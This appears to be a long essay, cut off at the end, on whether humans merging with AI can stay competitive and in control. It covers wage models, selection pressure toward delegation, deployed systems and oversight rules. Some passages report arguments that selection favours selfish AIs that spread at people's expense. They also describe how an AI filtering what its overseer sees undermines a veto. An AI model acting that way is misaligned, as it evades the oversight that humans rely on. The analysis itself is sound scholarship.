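value the person adds > wages + cost of delay

At a hypothetical insurer, an AI decides claims and an employee reviews 20 of its decisions an hour. She prevents one mistake in every 100 claims, net of the good decisions she spoils. A mistake costs the firm $600. Waiting for her costs $2 a claim, because some customers leave for a faster rival. The insurer then buys a better AI, which leaves her less to correct. Finally, she gets an implant that lets her work a quarter faster and halves the cost of waiting.

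| | First AI | Better AI | Better AI and implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed per hour | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Mistakes prevented | 1 in 100 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 250 |
| Value added per hour | $120 | $48 | $60 |
| Wages per hour | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Cost of delay per hour | $40 | $40 | $25 |
| Firm's gain from keeping her | $30 | −$42 | −$15 |

She still improves on the better AI's decisions, so the team has synergy, but the firm saves money by dismissing her. The implant reduces the firm's loss from keeping her but doesn't eliminate it, even before counting its price. To break even, she would have to prevent one mistake in 200, which would take better judgement as well as a faster link.

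The result depends on how much each mistake costs and which claims she reviews. If each mistake cost $6,000, she would be well worth keeping even without the implant. If the AI could pick out the doubtful tenth of claims that contain all the mistakes she would catch, she would prevent one mistake in every 25 claims she reviewed. That is worth $480 an hour, so the firm would keep her, but it would need only one reviewer for every ten it needed before. Competition can therefore remove most of the people long before it removes all of them.

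Firms can also misjudge what people add. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites the observation that companies' performance measures rarely capture careful checking. It argues that the real limit on growth is the cost of human verification, and that people will still be needed to set the direction, check the results and take on liability. If so, firms that dismiss their reviewers too early will eventually suffer for it. But mistakes can take years to surface, and by then these firms may have won their rivals' customers by charging less.

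### Comparative advantage and the ceiling on wages

Some economists expect people to have work even if AI is better at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at every task, because the better one can't do everything at once. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, discusses a popular version of this argument that compares people to ants. An advanced AI might still trade with the ants, because any time it spends on their work is time it can't spend on something more valuable.

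Suppose that in one hour a computer can either design 10 products or write 100 reports, while a person can either design a tenth of a product or write 10 reports. The computer is better at both, but if the person spends an hour writing 10 reports, she saves the computer six minutes, which is enough time for it to design one more product. The two therefore produce more in total when she writes reports than when she designs products.

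If a computer rents for $10 an hour and can do in six minutes what a worker does in an hour, no firm will pay her more than $1 an hour. If the price of computing halves, her highest possible wage falls to 50 cents. Comparative advantage means there is something useful for her to do, but it doesn't guarantee a wage she can live on. It also gives her little influence, since an employer who can replace her for $1 an hour has no reason to fear a strike.

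The same ceiling applies to the human part of a merged worker. Suppose she produces $50 of work an hour with $49 of rented computing, and an autonomous AI does the same work with $50 of computing. She keeps $1. A better interface might let her direct ten times as much computing, but she would also have to pay for it. If food and housing cost her $10 for each hour she works, she can't live on her earnings. The AI's $50 already covers its chips and electricity.

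### When computing can replace all work

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies this ceiling to a whole economy. He makes two main assumptions:

- With enough computing, AI can do every kind of valuable work, including physical work.
- The total amount of computing keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks, and crafts, hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. In his model, AI ends up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

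Comparative advantage need not leave people even one bottleneck to themselves. Suppose only people delivered goods, while AI produced ever more of everything else. Deliveries would limit the whole economy, and their price would rise until it became profitable to use some of the computing for deliveries too.

In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output ends up as

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

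People are paid for the computing they save. Their share of all income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), where *H* is the computing it would take to replace everyone's work and *Q* is the total amount of computing. This share shrinks towards zero because *Q* keeps growing and *H* does not. Workers who keep supplementary work earn less than the cost of replacing them, because otherwise firms would automate that work. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, but that in this future "we would not be missed".

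That future may be distant. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second and one brain 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. By these figures, eight billion brains still have thousands to millions of times as much processing power as the computers. AI can need much less computing than a brain for the same task, as it does for arithmetic, so we can't predict from these figures when the change would come. In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that people can remain cheaper long after automation becomes possible. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would still make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

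In Restrepo's final state, a merged worker produces only the sum of what her brain and the computing she uses would produce separately, because her brain counts towards *H* and the computing towards *Q*. Some merged people might do work that neither a brain nor an AI could do alone, but under the first assumption more computing could replace that work too.

The result depends on this first assumption. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes it by making physical tasks more expensive to automate than mental ones, and finds that people can then keep a positive share of income even if computing grows without limit. Moravec's paradox is that things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, are often hard for machines. This finding favors people with skilled hands, but it doesn't strengthen the case for merger, because a worker could carry out an AI's instructions through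 an earpiece.

### Wages on the way there

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as very small tasks ranked by complexity, measured by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and this level rises exponentially. Each task is necessary, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of another.

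The most important assumption is whether human work has a maximum complexity. If the brain's limited power sets a maximum, machines will eventually reach it. Otherwise, some tasks will always be left for people.

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A share that shrinks by about 1 percent a year but never reaches zero | Keep rising, roughly in line with output |
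| Baseline | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A long tail of hard tasks after a rapid start | Collapse, then start rising again around year 9 |

Wages can collapse before machines take over the last task. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks until labour is no longer scarce there, and some have to compete with machines directly. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, the economy ends up growing by 18 percent a year, but with their starting values the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5.

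This seems to contradict Restrepo, who argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer because some of them could then withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. But he compares the future with an economy that has no automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages never fall below what people would earn with no machines, but they do fall far below today's level because machines currently make the people who do the remaining tasks more valuable. Restrepo's zone would also need land and minerals that the AI economy might want, and he accepts that his argument fails if those are scarce. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that earns 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even with business as usual.

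If AI also speeds up invention, however, wages in the model can start growing again after the collapse, because technology makes all work more productive. Workers could then be better off than today while receiving a tiny share of what the economy produces.

Merger could help in this model by letting people do more complex tasks, but the benefit would be temporary. Korinek and Suh give two rates of progress, a doubling about every two years for computer chips and about every six months for the computing that goes into leading AI systems. If merger let people do tasks ten times as complex as before, machines would catch up in less than seven years at the slower rate and in 20 months at the faster one. Even Kurzweil's millionfold gain would last only 10 to 40 years, and if most of it came from computers in the cloud, an autonomous AI could use the same computers.

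### Weak links

The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect people to remain important for longer, because tasks that are hard to automate hold back everything else. This is called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) offers the historical parallel that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but average American incomes have kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

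In Jones and Tonetti's model, the strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose AI did some tasks in unlimited amounts, and those tasks now account for a share *s* of the economy. Output would then be multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 percent. If mental work accounts for a third of the economy, unlimited free mental work would raise output by only about 19 percent. But the result is very sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.75, the same mental work would more than triple output.

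What happens to people in the long run depends on a second assumption, whether AI can eventually do everything.

| Tasks AI can do eventually | People's share of income | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| All but a fixed share | Rises towards 100 percent | Speeds up, then falls to the rate at which people themselves improve |
| All but a share that keeps shrinking towards zero | Stays fairly stable | Speeds up slowly or explosively |
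| All | Falls to zero | Explodes |

People's share rises in the first case because machine-made goods become so cheap that nearly all spending goes to the tasks only people can do. This is the best economic argument for merger, because if an essential task needed a person, an implant that helped that person do it faster would benefit the whole economy. In a possible example from *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), computers invert matrices (a standard calculation on tables of numbers) very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

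But the limits on how fast people think would reduce the gain. High pay for such work also gives AI companies more reason to automate it, and Jones and Tonetti assume that firms automate tasks with above-average labour costs first. They say people will probably still do some jobs for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and comforting a confused patient at night. These jobs mostly need someone to be physically there, and it isn't obvious that an implant would help.

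The model's dates are much less certain than its logic. If AI continues past patterns of automation, incomes in 2060 will be only 13 percent higher than they would be with steady growth. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) expects at least 30 percent by then, because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones does. Jones and Tonetti had to estimate how many tasks firms had automated in the past by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement".

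Employment figures can't yet show whether competition removes people. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the early findings "weak signals", since lasting effects would probably take years to appear. Even decades of data might not be enough, because in Jones and Tonetti's slower calculation, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether people end up with all the income or none of it.

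### How delegation spreads

These economic models assume that firms choose whatever is most profitable. The selection arguments explain how an arrangement can spread even if most managers dislike it.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions without genes because they differ from one another, developers base new systems on old ones, and useful systems attract more users and imitators.

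Hendrycks mainly argues that this process will favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs that spread at people's expense whether or not they intend to. But the same reasoning applies to ways of running a company. In the scenario he describes, delegation spreads roughly like this:

1. AI becomes cheaper and more reliable than staff at some task, and a few firms hand the task over.
2. Managers check the AI's work at first. After months without needing to correct it, they stop checking to save money.
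3. They replace detailed instructions with broad goals, such as designing a new marketing campaign. To meet these goals, the AI gets access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.
4. Firms that delegate more outcompete firms that delegate less, which have to copy them or lose business.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes similar pressure on firms and adds several reasons it could build. A company can run as many copies of an AI as its computers can handle, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay social security contributions and follow safety and minimum-wage rules for human workers, but have few such obligations for AI. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer train for it, which gives firms another reason to automate.

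States face the same choice. A government that relies on people for defence and administration may fall behind one that gives more power to AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would also weaken citizens' influence over their governments, even if no AI sought power. States now need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives rulers a reason to keep them reasonably satisfied. If most revenue came from AI companies and machines did the policing, governments could come to resemble oil states, which depend less on their citizens and can ignore them.

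Merged workers would face most of these pressures. They would still need wages and training, and their employers would presumably still owe taxes on them. If learning when to overrule a particular AI takes years of working with it, few people would spend those years on a job they expected to lose. A merged worker could respond by letting the AI part do more of the work, but that would still be delegation to AI, just within one person.

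Hendrycks considers whether AIs might keep people involved because varied groups often make better decisions. He thinks this may hold at first but not once AI is better at everything, just as adding toddlers to a jury of adults would not make it more accurate. The comparison assumes a very large gap in ability. Diversity can outweigh a moderate one, as it did when doctors improved the AI diagnoses in the Max Planck study, but merged workers might form less independent opinions than those doctors did.

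These selection arguments are theoretical, and they depend on delegation improving results. Epoch AI, for example, would probably have done worse research if it had replaced its staff with the models it tested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. A financial crisis or a political revolt over lost jobs could interrupt that progress.

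### How strong the selection is

Even if delegation gives firms an advantage, it may take a long time to spread. Suppose firms that delegate start with a tenth of a market. If they grow by 5 percent a year and the others grow by 3 percent, they need about 114 years to reach half the market, but less than six years if they grow by 50 percent a year instead.

The size of the advantage matters just as much for merged workers. If a firm run by merged people grew by 45 percent a year and an autonomous rival grew by 50 percent, the merged firm would take about 65 years to fall from half the market to a tenth. A small biological disadvantage might therefore be bearable for a lifetime. But firms can copy a successful rival before they lose customers to it, so the shift could happen much faster than in this example.

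Selection is weaker where there are few rivals. A company with one or two competitors and high profits can afford to keep people it doesn't need, and it may have no rival that tries operating without them. Hendrycks's example of web browsers suggests that such protection can last for years but may not be permanent. Microsoft used its dominance to keep people on Internet Explorer, but they eventually moved to better browsers, and the company stopped releasing new versions in 2022.

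The outcome also depends on whether one side's growth comes at the other's expense. In the first example, firms that keep people still grow by 3 percent a year, so they lose market share without going out of business. A merged person who owns a firm could accept lower profits to stay involved, like a restaurant owner who insists on cooking. Staying involved is harder where rivals compete for something fixed, such as land or military superiority. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI companies could outbid people for land and energy, leaving people unable to afford even necessities in a rich economy.

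### Preferences, ownership and agreements

People may also keep work because customers want a person to do it. Thompson and colleagues mention sport, where spectators pay largely to see human athletes struggle. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

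They also explain why such preferences might not last. If AI judges were clearly fairer, it would be hard to justify letting human judges decide on people's freedom. A robot might also become so convincing that customers couldn't tell it from a person. Merging with AI could also remove what customers are paying for in this kind of work, since spectators who want to watch human athletes may not want to watch athletes with an AI in their heads.

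People who own computing can share in AI's gains without a job or an implant. Restrepo suggests that governments could pay everyone a universal income or treat computing as a public resource and distribute the returns. This may be a more reliable way than merger for people's living standards to keep up, because it works even if the human brain adds nothing.

However, ownership does not guarantee influence. Suppose your investments earn 18 percent a year and you spend 3 points of that, while an AI-run fund earns the same return and reinvests everything. After 27 years, you are more than 40 times richer, but the ratio of your wealth to the fund's has halved. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people remain wealthy while their share of economic power shrinks. They add that if people depend on the state for their income, the state gains power over them just as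 it stops needing their taxes. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, which would make redistribution harder.

Competitors could also agree to keep people involved. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition on which his argument depends. To calculate how much output might be lost, Korinek and Suh model a government that slows automation in their baseline scenario so that wages grow as fast as possible. The policy changes very little for the first 14 years, because wages are doing well anyway. After that, wages keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy loses a growing share of its potential output, eventually almost all of it.

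The temptation to break such an agreement would therefore grow every year, and a country that broke it could soon be far richer than those that kept it. Companies would also have increasing reason to lobby against it. Merged workers would make an agreement easier to keep if they reduced the output lost, but they would also make it harder to enforce, since inspectors would have to find out whether the person or the AI was making the decisions.

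## Deployed systems: where people were removed and where rules kept them

Stock exchanges, taxi companies, armies and chess federations have had to decide what people should do once a machine can do the main task faster or better. The people in these settings work beside machines and aren't merged with them, but a merged worker would face the same rivals and regulators.

| Setting | What people did | What removed or protected the role | What happened to performance |
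|---|---|---|---|
| Stock trading | Quoted prices and made trades | Speed removed them from most trades, but regulators require staff to limit and watch the programs | Cheaper trading, with occasional very fast failures |
| Driverless taxis | Drove | Software replaced the driver, with remote staff to help | Far fewer injury crashes by Waymo's count, but trouble on freeways |
| Air combat and targeting | Flew, chose targets and approved strikes | Military policy requires human judgement without saying how much | Faster targeting, with little public evidence about accuracy |
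| Chess between people | Chose the moves | The rules ban engines during play | Weaker play than an engine's, which people still pay to watch |

### Electronic trading

Until the early 2000s, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange handled most trading in the shares listed there. In 2003 the exchange automated its price quotes, a few stocks at a time, which made it easier for programs to trade. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used this staggered rollout to show that more algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, mainly for large companies' shares, so investors paid less to trade.

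People then became too slow to compete for individual trades. When news changes what a share is worth, firms race to trade at outdated prices, and only the fastest profits. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) found about one such race per minute in each of Britain's largest stocks. The races made up about a fifth of trading volume and most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 20,000 times as long. An implant could save the time it takes to move a finger, but the brain would still be thousands of times too slow.

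People still choose the trading strategies, write the programs and decide how much to risk. In August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital installed new software but missed one of its eight servers, which began sending unintended orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

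The SEC fined the trading firm Knight Capital $12 million under a rule that makes brokers block orders above preset limits. European rules require staff to monitor trading programs in real time and to be able to cancel all of the programs' outstanding orders at once. The programs trade too fast for anyone to judge each trade, but staff can set a program's limits beforehand and shut it down when something goes wrong.

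Some traders still work on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, which closed the floor in March 2020 because of the pandemic and traded entirely by computer. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Rösch, 2025) compared the affected stocks with similar ones that had never depended on a floor. Without floor traders, trading costs and volatility rose and prices became less accurate, especially around the opening and closing auctions. Markets were in turmoil that month, so the comparison may not have removed every other influence. It is still unusually direct evidence that people can improve a mostly automated system, here at the times of day when trading is most complicated and they have minutes to think.

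### Driverless cars

Waymo removed the human driver from its cars. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. An average over so many miles can hide rare situations in which people drive better. The analysis also compares the AI with a person driving alone, not with a person and an AI driving together.

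In 2013 Google tried combining human and automated driving by letting employees use cars that drove themselves on highways while the employees watched the road. The employees soon stopped watching, and at least one fell asleep. Google abandoned the design because drivers who haven't been following the traffic can't take over safely at short notice. The employees supervised poorly because they so rarely had to intervene, and a faster link to the car would not by itself have kept their attention on the road.

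Remote staff now do part of the work still left to people. When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, it can send a question to a person, who views the scene through the car's cameras and suggests what to do, but the software still drives. This helps only if the software detects that it needs help, so staff can't easily catch a wrong decision that the software assigns high confidence to.

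In November 2026 California banned Waymo from its freeways. Three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles acted because earlier corrections had not kept the cars out of construction zones. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

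Waymo then paused all its freeway rides, which it had offered in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that California's freeway ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, but the taxis kept running on city streets.

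California's officials overruled the AI through Waymo's permit. This took legal authority, but they didn't have to be in the cars or know how to drive. The case counts against the argument that people must merge with AI to stay in control of it. However, a state loses little by taking taxis off its freeways, and doing so gives no hostile state an advantage. Restricting an army's AI could.

### Centaur warfighting

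In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, was promoting "centaur warfighting", in which people and machines would fight as teams. He took the idea from freestyle chess, where teams of people and engines were already losing their lead over engines alone.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, later tested AI in air combat. In August 2020 a program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The program had perfect information about the other aircraft and took head-on shots that safety rules forbid pilots to attempt in training. In 2023 an AI flew a modified F-16 against a crewed one in actual flight. Safety pilots were on board but did not have to take over, and DARPA did not announce who won. The agency wanted AI to do the flying so that the pilot could manage the wider battle. It never matched a pilot with AI against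 the same AI alone, so these trials don't show which would fight better.

In its 2026 war with Iran, the US used AI in choosing targets, on a much larger scale. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* reports that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by April 9, using a system designed to cut the time for targeting decisions from days to seconds.

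A pace of a thousand targets in a day doesn't by itself prove that human approval was a formality, because people can review targets in parallel. That pace works out to one target every 86 seconds, but if each review took ten minutes, seven reviewers working at any one time could get through all of them. Planners may also have approved many targets before the war began. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) maintains that human judgement remained central to targeting.

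Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", CNN reported. People may have a smaller role than that suggests under a new targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April but has not released. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, which relies on a Bloomberg report, describes commanders who supervise the AI's recommendations and can veto them, sometimes within seconds, instead of approving each attack in advance. This account is second-hand, so the details are uncertain. If it is right, attacks now go ahead unless a commander vetoes them, and a commander who has no time to examine a target will let the AI's choice stand.

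### Which military rules are binding

Officials often promise to keep a "human in the loop". The loop is just the decision-making process, as US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) explains in *The End of the Loop*, which argues for meaningful human control. The phrase doesn't specify which step the person takes part in or what they can change.

| Rule or statement | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
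| Laws of war | Commanders' responsibility for strikes | Binding, but with no explicit limit on AI |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, reissued 2023 | Human judgement over the use of force | Binds the department, which can rewrite it |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | Political promise, known mainly from officials' remarks |
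| Geneva decision, November 2026 | Two years of work on rules for autonomous weapons | No new limits yet, and no decision on whether the rules will bind |

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A general who approved the start of a campaign and left every later strike to AI would arguably comply. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The earlier promise by Joe Biden and Xi is clearer because it concerns a single decision, whether to use nuclear weapons (Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*,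 2024).

The Geneva decision came from the 128 countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. Most favour a binding agreement, but decisions need everyone's consent, and the United States and Russia are reluctant. Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the text says "elaborate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). As the conference ended, the International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

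A future treaty could also define autonomous weapons so narrowly that it restricts almost nothing. Breaking Defense has reported that China counts a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off once it is running. A ban using that definition would exempt almost any weapon with an off switch, even if nobody ever had time to use it.

The Pentagon's directive has more practical force. It requires that weapons let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level. The directive also exempts cyberweapons, and an official told Breaking Defense when the 2023 version came out that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

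On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for removing barriers to rapid deployment. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that weaker testing or less human judgement could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Meanwhile, a Senate committee put the directive's wording into its draft of the annual defence bill, along with a requirement for "ultimate human responsibility", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A law would be harder for the Pentagon to change than its own directive. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to use a nuclear weapon, but it doesn't define human judgement for other attacks, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

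Preparations for autonomous war are moving faster than these rules. The Geneva talks are due to take two years. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing the command exactly two months after Hegseth proposed it.

### Chess between people

Chess federations enforce a simpler rule that players may not consult an engine during a game. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, gives the engine Stockfish a rating of about 3650, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human player ever. By the usual formula, a player 800 points weaker should score about one point in a hundred games, though the gap is only approximate because engines and people seldom play each other. Elite tournaments still go on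 because organisers and spectators want to know which person plays best.

Engines have still changed human chess. Masters prepare with them and often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory. All twelve slow games of the 2018 world championship match were draws. Players have responded with shuffled starting positions and faster games, and some now choose slightly inferior moves that their opponents won't have studied. Jacobs reports that the trainer Jan Gustafsson calls uncritical reliance on the engine "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays its top move. This reliance works until the opponent does something unexpected, because the player doesn't know why the engine's moves were good.

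Banning engines during chess games also has drawbacks. In Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*, Sam Kahn complains that accusations of cheating have become common and that engines have spoiled players' long post-game arguments. Kahn took part in those arguments for pleasure, and the ban doesn't preserve them.

Human chess survives because it is defined by who plays it. Someone who secretly copies Stockfish makes better moves but hasn't won a game of human chess. Most work in the economy isn't defined by who does it. A customer who orders a parcel wants it to arrive, and a bank that lets a computer sort its payments breaks no banking rule.

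Elections are closer to chess, because a vote counts as the voter's own choice and not as an estimate of the best government. Even a perfect prediction of every vote would not be an election. Juries are partly like this, although a defendant also cares whether the verdict is correct. In politics, as in chess, the rules reserve only the official move for a person. A legislator may still let AI write the bill, supply the arguments and recommend how to vote, and could end up simply approving its choices.

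Countries also compete with one another, and no governing body can disqualify a country for using AI. Voters may insist on human ministers at home, but they can't make a rival government keep human ministers too.

Merged people would gain little from contests reserved for humans, since a chess player with an implanted engine would be breaking the rules. Voters might accept a merged candidate, but people without implants can already vote and stand for office.

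### Being present and changing the outcome

A rule can require a person's presence much more easily than it can ensure that the person's judgment affects the outcome, as two military cases show. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and because ground radar had not confirmed the launch. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

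Both systems had a person in the loop. Petrov had a reason to doubt the machine and a second source to compare it with. The Patriot crew lacked full communications with other units, and British investigators found that the crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The crew needed independent information and practice at doubting the system more than they needed the few seconds a brain link might have saved.

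With some exceptions, European data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means. Schufa, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the loan decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that the score itself can count as an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. Having a bank employee sign off on the loan may therefore not be enough to avoid the restriction on automated decisions.

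Such rulings are useful because ordinary oversight rules often assume abilities that people don't have. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight they call for. Green also warns that a human overseer can make a faulty system look acceptable. A better rule would require agencies to record how often their staff overrule the AI and whether those decisions turn out well. These records would show whether staff and AI together do better than the AI alone. If they do worse, the agency would have to choose between accuracy and human involvement.

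### Whether the rules last

Rules that keep people involved can last when someone has to answer for the result. Knight's fine gave other brokers a reason to employ staff who understand their programs. Courts and elected governments have a further reason to keep people involved, since the public is more likely to accept a decision from someone it can question or vote out. Rival states can also keep to limits that suit them all. In 1995, before any army had adopted blinding lasers as standard weapons, countries added a ban on them to the convention they discussed in Geneva this November.

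But blinding lasers were easy to give up because other weapons could do their job, whereas autonomy could improve almost every weapon an army has. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which had accepted the treaty banning anti-personnel mines when they felt safer, moved to leave it, citing the threat from Russia. A promise to keep people in control is also harder to check than a ban on mines. An inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether a person approves its attacks, and a software update could quickly change whether one does.

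The selection arguments are therefore strongest in war, where no authority governs all the rivals. Brokers in one market answer to the same regulator, and every taxi company in California needs a permit from the same department, so none of them gains by dropping a safeguard that the authorities enforce. A state that waits for human approval can't be sure its enemy will do the same. Even then, it may keep the officer in the role but shorten the time for a veto, which honors the wording of a promise of human oversight with almost no military disadvantage.

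Rules that still require a human protect unmerged workers as much as merged ones. If a law requires only a human signature, an employer can hire the cheapest qualified person, who needs no implant. Merged workers would have an advantage only if a rule required real understanding of what the AI was doing and merging gave them it.

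## Philosophical argument: whether a merged person who keeps up is still in control

Suppose engineers solve every technical problem and a merged person matches an autonomous AI on speed, cost and accuracy. Merged people would then be competitive, but supporters of merger also promise that people will stay in control. Imagine a merged investor whose AI part decides to sell the company she founded. The argument against merger turns on whether she can stop the sale:

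1. Either the human part can veto what the AI part does, or it can't.
2. If it can, the merged person is as slow and as fallible as the veto, and falls behind an autonomous AI that has no veto to wait for.
3. If it can't, the merged person may keep up, but the human part is not in control.
4. So if a merged person keeps up, the human part is not in control.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. Premise 1 is hard to deny for any single decision, but a merged person may be able to veto some decisions and not others. The investor might be able to stop the sale of a company but not a trade that takes a few millionths of a second. Supporters of merger can therefore try to keep the most important vetoes and give up the rest.

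### Rare vetoes

Premise 2 is too strong, because the investor's veto slows the work only if the AI part has to wait for her decision. If the AI part goes ahead unless she stops it, there is no wait, but she can prevent only harm that takes longer to happen than she takes to notice it.

Even approval in advance slows her only slightly if it is rare. Suppose all work stops for ten minutes a day, or 0.7 percent of the day, while she approves the main goals. If an autonomous rival's wealth grows by 50 percent a year and hers by 49.65 percent, the ratio of her wealth to the rival's takes about 300 years to halve. A ten-minute delay could still be fatal in a cyberattack, but she could tolerate it in most business.

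A merged person's mistakes matter less if she seldom overrules her AI part, unless she gets the biggest decisions wrong. She improves on the AI's decisions only if the AI is wrong more often than right when she overrules it. But she might accept slightly worse results to stay in control.

A rare veto doesn't give her much control, however. If the AI part makes a million decisions a day and she examines 100 at random, her chance of seeing any particular bad one is 1 in 10,000. If the AI part chooses which decisions to show her, she depends on it to identify the ones she would object to, as Waymo's remote staff depend on the car to alert them when it needs help.

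Reserving the veto for goals and major plans has the same weakness. If the AI part considers a thousand plans and shows her three, it makes 8.4 bits of the choice and she makes only 1.6.

Rare vetoes preserve some human control, but they don't require an implant, since an owner can approve an autonomous AI's goals from a keyboard.

### Setting the goals and leaving the rest to AI

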